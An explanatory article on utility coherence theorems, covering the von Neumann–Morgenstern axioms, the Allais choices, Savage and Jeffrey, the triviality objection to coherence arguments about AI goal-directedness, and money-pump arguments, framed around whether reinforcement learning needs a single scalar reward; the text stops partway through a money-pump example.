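# Utility coherence theorems and whether reinforcement learning must use a single scalar reward

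## Preferences, utility and reward: what the question asks

Utility coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Each theorem lists conditions on an agent's preferences and connects them to a numerical description of how the agent chooses. The best known, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) published in the 1940s, shows that preferences meeting its four conditions rank uncertain prospects by the expected value of one utility function. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its practitioners usually write the goal as a sum of rewards, each a single number, or scalar, which assumes more than the vNM theorem establishes.

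Researchers disagree about whether every goal has to be expressed as a single scalar reward, partly because utility theory and reinforcement learning use similar words for different things. A utility is a number assigned to a whole outcome, a reward is a number assigned to one step on the way there, and a preference is a comparison that can be stated without numbers.

### Preferences and utility

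Suppose a courier firm wants a delivery robot that is fast, safe and uses little battery power. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) discuss an autonomous taxi with three similar aims and ask how anyone could combine them into one number.

An outcome is whatever the preferences are about. Here it is a whole delivery, including its duration, energy use and number of near misses with pedestrians. The firm's preference relation compares outcomes in pairs. Definitions usually start with weak preference, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The firm weakly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B. It strictly prefers A to B if it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

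The firm may also weakly prefer neither option to the other. It then has no ranking of the pair, which is different from being indifferent. As Bowling and colleagues note, someone equally satisfied with an apple and a banana has compared them and judged them equal, whereas someone who has to rank justice against mercy may have no such judgment.

Routes rarely have certain outcomes, so the firm needs preferences over lotteries too. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Say the robot can go through the market or along the canal:

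| Route | Probability | Minutes | Near misses | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, clear | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Market, crowded | 0.1 | 30 | 1 | 60 |
| Canal | 1 | 14 | 0 | 50 |

On average, the market route takes 12 minutes, uses 42 watt-hours and has 0.1 near misses. It is faster than the canal route and uses less energy, but it is less safe.

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. The function represents the firm's preferences if the firm weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Suppose the firm's utility function starts at zero and subtracts 1 point per minute, 0.1 per watt-hour and 30 per near miss. The market route then has an expected utility of −12 − 4.2 − 3 = −19.2 and the canal route −14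 − 5 = −19, so the firm prefers the canal. If the penalty is 20 points per near miss, it prefers the market, by −18.2 to −19. At 28 points the routes tie. The penalty has to come from the firm's preferences, because mathematics doesn't determine it.

A score of −19 also means nothing on its own. The vNM theorem fixes a utility function only up to the choice of zero and unit, so doubling every utility and adding 100 leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026) make this point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* using a distinction from linguistics. They argue that utilities and rewards are syntax and that their meaning lies in the preference relation they refer to, so two functions with quite different numbers can mean the same thing.

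### Policies, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models the robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the robot's position and battery charge, for example), actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state, but a policy may also use the whole history of observations and actions.

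A policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over histories. If outcomes are histories, then choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. Bowling and colleagues use this to apply decision theory to reinforcement learning, and they compare policies by comparing their distributions over histories.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a history. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

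G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return is finite even in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The standard objective is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. For example, a penalty of one point for each minute of a trip is Markov, but a bonus for beating yesterday's time is Markov only if the state includes yesterday's time.

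Rewards express a goal only together with a rule for combining them. Abel and Ho ask what the reward sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 could mean. If the rewards are simply added, it is worth 5 and beats the sequence 3, 0, 0, 0, which is worth 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first sequence is worth 2 and the second is still worth 3, so the preference reverses even though the rewards are the same.

A vector reward has one number for each objective. The robot's could be minus the minutes, minus the near misses and minus the watt-hours of the latest step. Without discounting, the expected return is then (−12, −0.1, −42) for the market route and (−14, 0, −50) for the canal route. The market route is better on time and energy but worse on near misses, so summing the rewards over steps is not enough to choose between them. That also takes something like a weight on near misses, a rule that safety comes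 first, or a person who decides.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the field's working assumption its best-known wording. His reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be usefully understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Bowling and colleagues trace it to a 2004 web page of Sutton's, and Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* gives the same year. Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, may share the credit, since the slides for Bowling and colleagues' talk attribute the sentence jointly to him and Sutton.

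It began as a modest proposal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, write that its purpose was to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done earlier. They list it among the field's dogmas all the same, because researchers so often presuppose it. More hangs on it for anyone who also accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On those two premises, Bowling and colleagues observe, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. (The later claim that "reward is enough" for intelligence is a separate hypothesis.)

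Sutton's sentence makes several assumptions. "Expected value" excludes a firm that judges routes by their worst case. "Cumulative sum" divides the goal into steps, though a step's reward might still depend on everything that came before. "Scalar" means that speed, safety and energy are combined into one number. "Received" means that the learner gets this number as part of its input. The hypothesis also covers all goals, including those of people who have never fully ranked their options.

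### Five commitments

"Must everything reduce to one scalar?" is therefore several questions. A goal and the setup for training on it can involve five different commitments:

1. A complete ranking of lotteries: for any two lotteries, the firm prefers one or is indifferent, and its comparisons are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). For example, the firm can rank the market against the canal, and do the same for every other pair of prospects.
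2. A ranking that follows one real number: some function gives each lottery a number, and the firm weakly prefers whichever lottery has the higher one. For example, the firm scores each route by minus its slowest possible time, −30 for the market and −14 for the canal.
3. That number is an expected utility: it is the average of the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the firm compares −19.2 with −19 and sends the robot along the canal.
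4. The expected utility is a discounted sum of Markov rewards: the value of a history is the sum of rewards for its separate transitions, with later ones discounted, and the firm ranks policies by the expectation of that sum. For example, the firm charges for each minute, watt-hour and near miss as it occurs, and the robot's utility is minus the (perhaps discounted) bill.
5. The learner receives one number per step: the training signal is a scalar. For example, after each second of driving the training program passes the robot −0.02, with no separate figures for time, safety and energy.

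The commitments about the firm's goal get stronger down the list. A discounted sum of rewards is a utility for the whole history, so its expectation is an expected utility. Expected utilities are real numbers, and any two real numbers can be compared, so a ranking based on them is complete.

None of these inferences works in reverse. A firm that minimises expected near misses first, and uses expected minutes only to break ties, has a complete ranking, but assigning one real number to each lottery cannot reproduce that ranking over all lotteries. Ranking routes by their slowest possible time does assign each route a real number, but that number is not an expected utility because it ignores how likely the slow trip is. A customer who values a pair of shoes only once both have arrived may rank whole days by expected utility, but no fixed reward per shoe adds up to that utility. A Markov reward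 could capture that goal only if the state recorded which shoe had already arrived.

Even the assumption that preferences form a complete ranking is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* offers completeness and transitivity as a preliminary characterisation of rational preference, but calls even these contentious. Abel and colleagues argue that a designer who writes down a Markov reward has accepted completeness and four further conditions, and so should ask whether the goal meets them. They suggest that a goal might not if it involves both happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable.

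### The goal and the training signal

Using one number per step describes how someone trains the robot. The other four commitments describe a goal, or the preferences of whoever holds it. Whether the training uses one number per step doesn't determine whether the other four commitments hold, and vice versa.

A firm whose preferences satisfy all four can still train the robot without a scalar signal. It could steer the robot through a few deliveries as a demonstration, or show it pairs of recorded deliveries and mark the better one in each pair. Bowling and colleagues cite demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories as common ways for designers to express preferences. The firm could also send the three figures for time, safety and energy separately.

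Now suppose a firm has never decided how many minutes a near miss is worth. The training program needs a figure, so an engineer enters 30. The robot then learns from one number per step, even though the firm still has no complete ranking.

The scalar reward does not determine the robot's own preferences either, if it has any. The training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the robot's policy, but the resulting policy also depends on which streets the robot practised on and when the engineers stopped training. Abel and colleagues quote a standard textbook's caution that an agent trying to maximise a quantity may never reach the maximum. Two robots with the same reward function could drive identically on every street they had practised on, but differently the first time it snowed. Researchers would have to examine a trained robot's choices to find out whether they follow one utility function.

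It therefore matters whose goal it is. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. With a "subjective" goal, the maximising agent also holds the preferences and can compute the reward from its own observations. With an "objective" goal, a designer holds the preferences and sends the learning signal, perhaps after observing more than the agent can. The courier firm is in the designer's position, and may learn from a pedestrian's complaint about a near miss that the robot's sensors did not register.

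### Avoiding a commitment and relocating it

Many alternatives to scalar reward drop one of these commitments at one step, but the commitment may come back at another. A setup avoids a commitment if no step makes it, from stating the goal, through training and selecting a policy, to the robot's actions on the street. It relocates a commitment if one step does without it but another step, or another person, makes it.

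Suppose the engineers train on vector rewards and get twenty policies, each better than any other on at least one of the three objectives. Training didn't require them to combine the objectives into a single score. A manager then picks the policy with the best total, counting each near miss as 30 points. By choosing that number, the manager commits to a single score when selecting a policy, instead of the engineers doing so for training.

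A different manager rules out the policies that exceed the speed limit for pavements and picks one of the rest at random. Nobody in the firm has compared the remaining policies with one another, so if no other step does, the setup has avoided a complete ranking. An observer could still invent a utility function that fits this decision, since some function fits any single choice.

Leaving the choice of tradeoff until after training can still be useful. An engineer who sets the penalty for a near miss before training has to guess how it will affect the results. The manager choosing from a menu of trained policies can see how many extra minutes each reduction in near misses requires before deciding how many minutes avoiding one is worth.

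## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a courier firm's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, utilities for its possible deliveries can be derived from those preferences. None of the conditions involves utility, so the theorem applies even if, as is likely, the firm keeps no list of utilities.

### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B if the firm weakly prefers A to B, A ≻ B if it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be single outcomes or lotteries. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, the four conditions, or axioms, are:

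- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The firm can rank any two lotteries, though it may rank them equally.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The firm's strict preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing both options with the same chance of the same third thing doesn't change which of them the firm prefers.
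- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1. If the firm ranks B between A and C, there are odds at which it would just as soon gamble on A and C as have B.

Bowling and colleagues explain independence with the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. This person must choose between two coins with the same bias. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. The choice of coin matters only on heads, when it is a choice between an apple and a banana, so the person should pick the apple coin whatever the bias. Although this sounds plausible, early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted the axiom, and it is still the one critics attack most often.

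Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Let A be a fast delivery, B a slow one and C a collision. A firm that would not accept any risk of a collision, however small, to make its deliveries faster violates the axiom, because there is no probability of collision at which it would be indifferent between B and a gamble between A and C.

The teaching notes *Utility Theory* divide the assumptions into six rather than four. Under one of them, decomposability, only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages of chance produce them. The four-axiom version assumes this implicitly by treating a lottery as just a probability distribution over outcomes. The assumption fails for a gambler who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw, unless the suspense is part of the outcome.

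### The theorem and its proof

The theorem runs in both directions. Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. The function is also unique up to positive affine transformation: another function v represents the same preferences in this way exactly when v = au + b, with a greater than zero.

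Any preferences that follow expected utility satisfy all four axioms, so rejecting any axiom means rejecting expected utility. The mathematics is not in dispute. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

The proof assigns utilities by comparing each outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the firm ranks A best, B in the middle and C worst. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offer the firm a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. If p is 1, the firm prefers the gamble, and if p is 0, it prefers B. By continuity, there is a p at which it is indifferent. If that p is 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7.

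That single answer determines how the firm ranks every lottery over the three outcomes. For example, the firm might compare a 0.5 chance of A with a 0.6 chance of B, where each lottery otherwise gives C. It is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A (otherwise C), so by independence it is also indifferent to replacing B with that gamble in the second lottery. A 0.6 chance of B is therefore as good as a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of A. Both lotteries now contain only A and C, so the firm prefers the first, which has the higher chance of A. Their expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.42, because a lottery's expected utility on this scale is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between A and C.

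Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* follows this plan for any finite set of prizes. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best outcome and a worst one. (If the firm is indifferent between them, every outcome has the same utility and there is nothing more to prove.) Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better. For example, suppose one gamble gives a 0.5 chance of A and another gives a 0.42 chance of A, with C otherwise. They share a 0.42 chance of A and a 0.5 chance of C, and differ only in the remaining 0.08, where the first gives A and the second gives C. So each outcome has exactly one break-even probability, which is its utility. Replacing each outcome with its equivalent gamble, as with B above, turns any lottery into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ).

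Bowling and colleagues allow infinitely many histories, so there may be no best or worst history. The same method works with any two outcomes that the firm does not rank equally, such as A and C, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If the firm prefers D to A, then for some probability q it is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives D with probability q and C otherwise. The gamble's expected utility, q × u(D), must equal 1, so u(D) = 1/q.

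Calibration also explains the uniqueness clause. The numbers for A and C were arbitrary; with 5 and 1 in place of 1 and 0, B would get 3.8, which is still seven-tenths of the way from C to A. Once those two numbers are chosen, the utility of every other outcome is fixed.

The courier firm's utilities in the earlier example were −14 for a clear market, −19 for the canal and −66 for a crowded market. Adding 66 and dividing by 52 turns these into 1, about 0.904 and 0. The firm would therefore be indifferent between the two routes if the market had about a 0.904 chance of being clear. The actual chance is 0.9, so the firm narrowly prefers the canal.

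Because the end points of the utility scale are arbitrary, the theorem gives no basis for comparing utilities between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two people can rank every lottery the same way even if the first finds some options excellent and others torture, while the second thinks none of them is very good.

### What each axiom contributes

An ordinal utility function assigns numbers to options so that the order of the numbers matches a preference ranking. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The sizes of the numbers carry no information, so averaging them is meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pair of options has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the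 options unchanged but raises the second pair's average to 5, so the second pair now has the higher average.

Even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, and completeness and transitivity may not be enough to assign numbers to the members of an infinite set. Continuity makes this possible by placing every outcome on a single scale between two others, so one real number is enough and the firm doesn't need a separate, higher-priority number for safety.

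The independence axiom is why a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. It implies that each outcome contributes the same amount per unit of probability, regardless of the other possible outcomes.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais, a French economist, described two choices that lead many people to violate independence. Imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

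| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose option 1 over option 2 because it guarantees a fortune. Many choose option 4 over option 3 because they will probably win nothing either way, an 11% chance feels much like a 10% chance, and option 4's prize is five times as large.

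No utility function fits both choices. With the utility of winning nothing set to 0, preferring option 1 to option 2 means that u(100) > 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500), or 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). Preferring option 4 to option 3 means that 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100), which contradicts the previous inequality.

Options 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12–100, the last column of the table, and so do options 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, option 1 is identical to option 3, and option 2 to option 4. By independence, the last column should make no difference, but people who make the usual choices reverse their preference because of it. Ordinary caution about money is consistent with expected utility, since someone for whom 500 million is barely better than 100 million can follow it by taking options 1 and 3.

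One defence of independence is that the table leaves out regret. A person who takes option 2 and draws ticket 1 wins nothing, knowing that they turned down a certain 100 million. After option 4, the same ticket is ordinary bad luck. If the regret is part of the outcome, the two zeros are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. Suppose that winning nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. The usual choices then fit expected utility as long as the regret lowers utility by more than 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, arguing that if the context of a choice affects how someone perceives an option, the description of the option should include that.

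This saves the axiom but makes it harder to violate, because someone who may split outcomes whenever a pattern of choices looks inconsistent will never find an inconsistency. It also creates a difficulty for the theorem, which requires preferences over every lottery. Some lotteries would now include regret at refusing a certain fortune that nobody had offered.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, thought the usual choices were a mistake, though he had made them himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he described laying out the options by ticket, as in the table, and then switching from option 4 to option 3. On this view Allais discovered something about human psychology, and independence remains a standard for rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from expected utility as a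 theory of how they do decide. But a person who studies the table, understands it and sticks to both choices hasn't made a slip. Calling that person irrational requires a further argument, for instance that violating independence leaves people worse off.

Other theorists accept the choices and weaken the axiom. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst prize and adding each possible gain in utility, weighted by some function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the function is the square of the probability. Option 1 is then worth 1 and option 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10², or about 0.99. Option 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and option 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. Option 1 is therefore better than option 2, and option 4 is better than option 3, which matches what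 most people choose.

Someone with these preferences still has a complete ranking, which can be represented by assigning each option a single real number. So the Allais choices are evidence against expected utility, but not against reducing preferences to a scalar. The wider dispute over expected utility theory is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory, each of which has led to rival theories.

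### Deriving the probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, which suits a casino, where the odds are known, better than a street market. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. The firm ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Suppose the firm is indifferent between winning €100 if the market is clear and winning €100 if it draws a white ball from an urn in which 90 of the 100 balls are white. Then it treats a clear market as 90% likely. If its preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits such comparisons, and the firm ranks acts by expected utility using those probabilities. Savage's sure-thing principle has the same role as the independence axiom, so the Allais choices violate it too. The theorem also requires preferences over very strange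 acts, because an act can pair any consequence with any state. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay comparing Savage's approach with its main rival, gives the example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin.

That rival comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who built it on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. As the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, Jeffrey replaced Savage's separate acts, states and consequences with a single collection of propositions. "The robot takes the canal" and "the market is crowded" are both propositions, and the firm can have a probability and a desirability for each. The desirability of "X or Y", for incompatible X and Y, is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. The firm can leave out gambles that it thinks could never happen, but its preferences no longer determine a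 single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) observe in *Notes to Decision Theory*. For example, the firm might give "clear" and "crowded" a probability of 0.5 each and desirabilities of 1 and −1, or it might give them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and desirabilities of ⅔ and −2. "Clear or crowded" has a desirability of 0 in both cases, and the three propositions keep their order. Someone who knew only the firm's preferences among them could not tell whether it thought crowds were fairly likely and bad, or less likely but worse.

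### What the representation describes

A utility function of this kind describes preferences. The canal's 0.904 summarises which gambles the firm would accept in exchange for it. The managers may have arrived at those preferences through argument, habit or a rule of thumb, without anyone calculating a utility. Advising the firm to choose the canal because it has the higher expected utility would be circular, since the number is higher only because the firm prefers the canal.

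The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* distinguishes the claim that someone's choices fit a set of utilities and degrees of belief from the bolder claim that they fit because the person really has such desires and beliefs, which determine the choices. A representation theorem supports only the first claim.

Even the expected-utility formula is partly a matter of convenience. Raising e to the power of each lottery's expected utility keeps the lotteries in the same order, but the result is no longer a probability-weighted average of the numbers for the outcomes. Both formulas fit the firm's preferences equally well, so the preferences alone cannot show that anything inside the firm computes an average.

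The same caution applies to a trained robot. A utility function that fits its choices need not correspond to any variable in its software.

Many philosophers nevertheless consider the theorems important for what they imply about how to choose rationally. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls them the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational choices maximise subjective expected utility, because they derive it from modest-looking constraints on preferences. Designers can also use the theorems to guide choices. A firm that accepts the axioms can assign utilities to a few outcomes it understands well, then calculate a ranking of thousands of lotteries over those outcomes that it has never considered.

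### The triviality objection

Some AI researchers have drawn a much stronger conclusion from such theorems, namely that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the term as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his case to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense.

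The premise about "any behaviour" is easy to prove if outcomes are whole histories. Suppose a faulty robot drives in circles outside the depot until its battery dies. If every history in which the robot does exactly what its program makes it do has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the robot's expected utility is 1, the highest possible. The same method works for a robot that delivers parcels and for one that never moves.

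According to the comment, this argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Grace also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments do push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. Both replies can be right even if the recipe works.

The vNM theorem still has content despite this recipe, because it concerns preferences over all lotteries, including those that nobody ever offers the agent. For example, a manager asked to compare lotteries over whole histories can give answers with the Allais pattern, which no utility function over those histories will fit. But the recipe does trivialise the inference from observed behaviour, because watching a robot shows only what it did with the options it had, and some utility function always fits that.

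John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, agrees that utility functions over whole trajectories can fit any behavior, so he considers only utility functions over end states. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a game in which a player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise nothing happens), or halve it if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Only the final number earns points.

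From 23, these moves lead to 25, 22, 23 and 70. So the value of holding 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. This condition holds however many points each final number is worth. Wentworth argues that a system whose stored values break such conditions cannot be maximising any utility function over end states. This is slightly too strict as a test of behaviour, because adding 5 to every value with four turns left would break the condition without changing the player's choices.

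His test of choices avoids this problem. A system starts with one item and finishes with one item a moment later. It swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie, when it could have kept what it had. If it strictly prefers what it chooses each time, the carrot must have higher utility than the cookie, the pizza higher than the carrot and the cookie higher than the pizza, which is impossible. A utility function over items can fit these swaps only if it rates all three equally. A utility function over whole trajectories can fit them even with strict preferences, by adding a point for each swap.

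Stating the coherence claim in terms of resources also makes it non-trivial, whether or not it is true. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes a version in which any system that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner", meaning that it could have had more of one resource without having less of any other. An observer who has listed battery charge as a resource can measure how much the circling robot wasted, and cannot then excuse the waste by deciding that circling was the robot's goal.

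The restriction to end states has limits. Wentworth's examples involve no probabilities, so they test whether preferences are circular, not whether they satisfy independence. How much the restriction excludes also depends on the environment. A commenter on the post describes an environment in which no state recurs and there is only one path between any two states. There, the whole history can be inferred from the end state, and every fixed policy passes the test. The same would be true of a delivery robot that kept a complete log of its trip, if the log counted as part of the end state.

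Reinforcement learning usually gives rewards along the way, and Wentworth shows, in reply to another reader, that a suitable choice of utilities for individual steps can produce any value function. The recipe for the circling robot also works step by step. If the robot always takes the same action in a given state, a Markov reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes its behaviour optimal. Finding a reward function that fits a robot's behaviour is therefore only weak evidence about its goals.

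People also care about how an outcome is reached. One commenter gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity throughout. Similarly, if a courier firm cares how its robot treats pedestrians on the way, its description of each outcome has to include the journey. Each added detail makes it harder to show that a choice violated an axiom, because an observer can explain an odd choice as a preference for that detail.

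## Money pumps, Dutch books and dominated strategies

A firm that learns of the vNM axioms may ask what it would lose by breaking them. One common answer is that other people could lead it, one acceptable trade at a time, to something worse than it could have kept. AI researchers turned this answer into a prediction about future systems, the coherence argument:

1. An agent whose preferences do not fit expected utility maximisation is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
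2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit expected utility maximisation.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and no worse in the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. However many apples she thinks an orange is worth, she would have done better not to trade.

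The argument seems to have started with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In 2007 he claimed to derive the vNM theorem by replacing its axioms with the assumption that a system has no "vulnerabilities", which would make it lose resources for no benefit. The Arbital article *Coherence theorems* repeats his example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on taxis. Yudkowsky's essay made the idea widely known among AI safety researchers. It refers to a large family of coherence theorems that all point towards expected utility, although a footnote says that its demonstrations are only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

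Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He defends the second premise by arguing that people may be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a system much more capable than they are, so it would look coherent to them.

### A money pump against circular preferences

Suppose the courier firm ranks three robots on speed, safety and battery life, and prefers one robot to another when the first ranks higher on at least two of these.

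| Robot | Speed | Safety | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The firm prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It owns A and pays a dealer €10 to swap it for C. It then pays €10 to swap C for B and another €10 to swap B for A. It has its original robot back and is €30 poorer.

This works only if the firm would pay €10 each time to swap its robot for one it prefers. A firm that would not pay even a cent to swap would lose no money, but it would be odd to say that it preferred the other robot.

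The pump also requires the firm to be short-sighted. *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim treats each choice as its last, when it could consider the whole series of offers. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. He uses backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back from there. If the firm had B at the third offer, it would pay for A. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with A, and the firm prefers to keep C. So accepting the first offer means ending up with C for €10, which the firm prefers to A. It makes that one trade and stops, with no reason for regret.

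Gustafsson then changes the order of the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The firm again starts with A, and the dealer announces all three offers in advance:

1. Pay €10 to keep A, and the dealer will leave.
2. If the firm refuses, it can swap A for B, free of charge, and the dealer will leave.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C, free of charge.

At the third offer the firm would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, so the firm would take B. Refusing the first offer means getting B, and the firm prefers paying €10 for A to getting B. So it pays €10 to keep a robot that it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

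The conclusion that the firm's preferences are irrational depends on several assumptions. The firm must know every offer in advance, since losing to a better-informed dealer would prove little. It must also predict its own later choices correctly. At each offer, it must consider only the options still open, a condition that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free. Lastly, it assumes that if preferences would force an agent to do this in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely such a dealer is.

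### Sticking to a plan

The firm could avoid the fee by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It violates separability, since the firm turns down C at the third offer only because of a decision it made earlier.

Gustafsson considers several versions of resolute choice as replies to the argument and rejects them all. If the firm still prefers C when the third offer comes, then refusing the offer means acting against that preference. If making the plan changed its preferences, then it escaped by giving up its circular preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show it should do. And if it now cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it is giving weight to something that no longer matters, like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

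This is more convincing for a person, who can always reconsider, than for a robot, since an engineer could install a complete plan that the robot cannot depart from. Gustafsson answers that binding oneself is an extra option, which the original problem doesn't include, and that a dealer could make it too expensive to be worth taking. That is a fair reply if the question is whether circular preferences are rational. But predicting what AI systems will be like requires knowing how often they can bind themselves easily, and software often can.

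### A money pump against violations of independence

Yudkowsky simplifies the Allais choices as follows:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | $1 million |
| 1B | 90% | $5 million |
| 2A | 50% | $1 million |
| 2B | 45% | $5 million |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. Options 2A and 2B are 1A and 1B preceded by a coin toss. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets 1A or 1B, respectively. As with Allais's original choices, no utility function fits both preferences.

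In Yudkowsky's pump, a switch set to A or B determines which gamble the player gets if a coin lands tails. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player then faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

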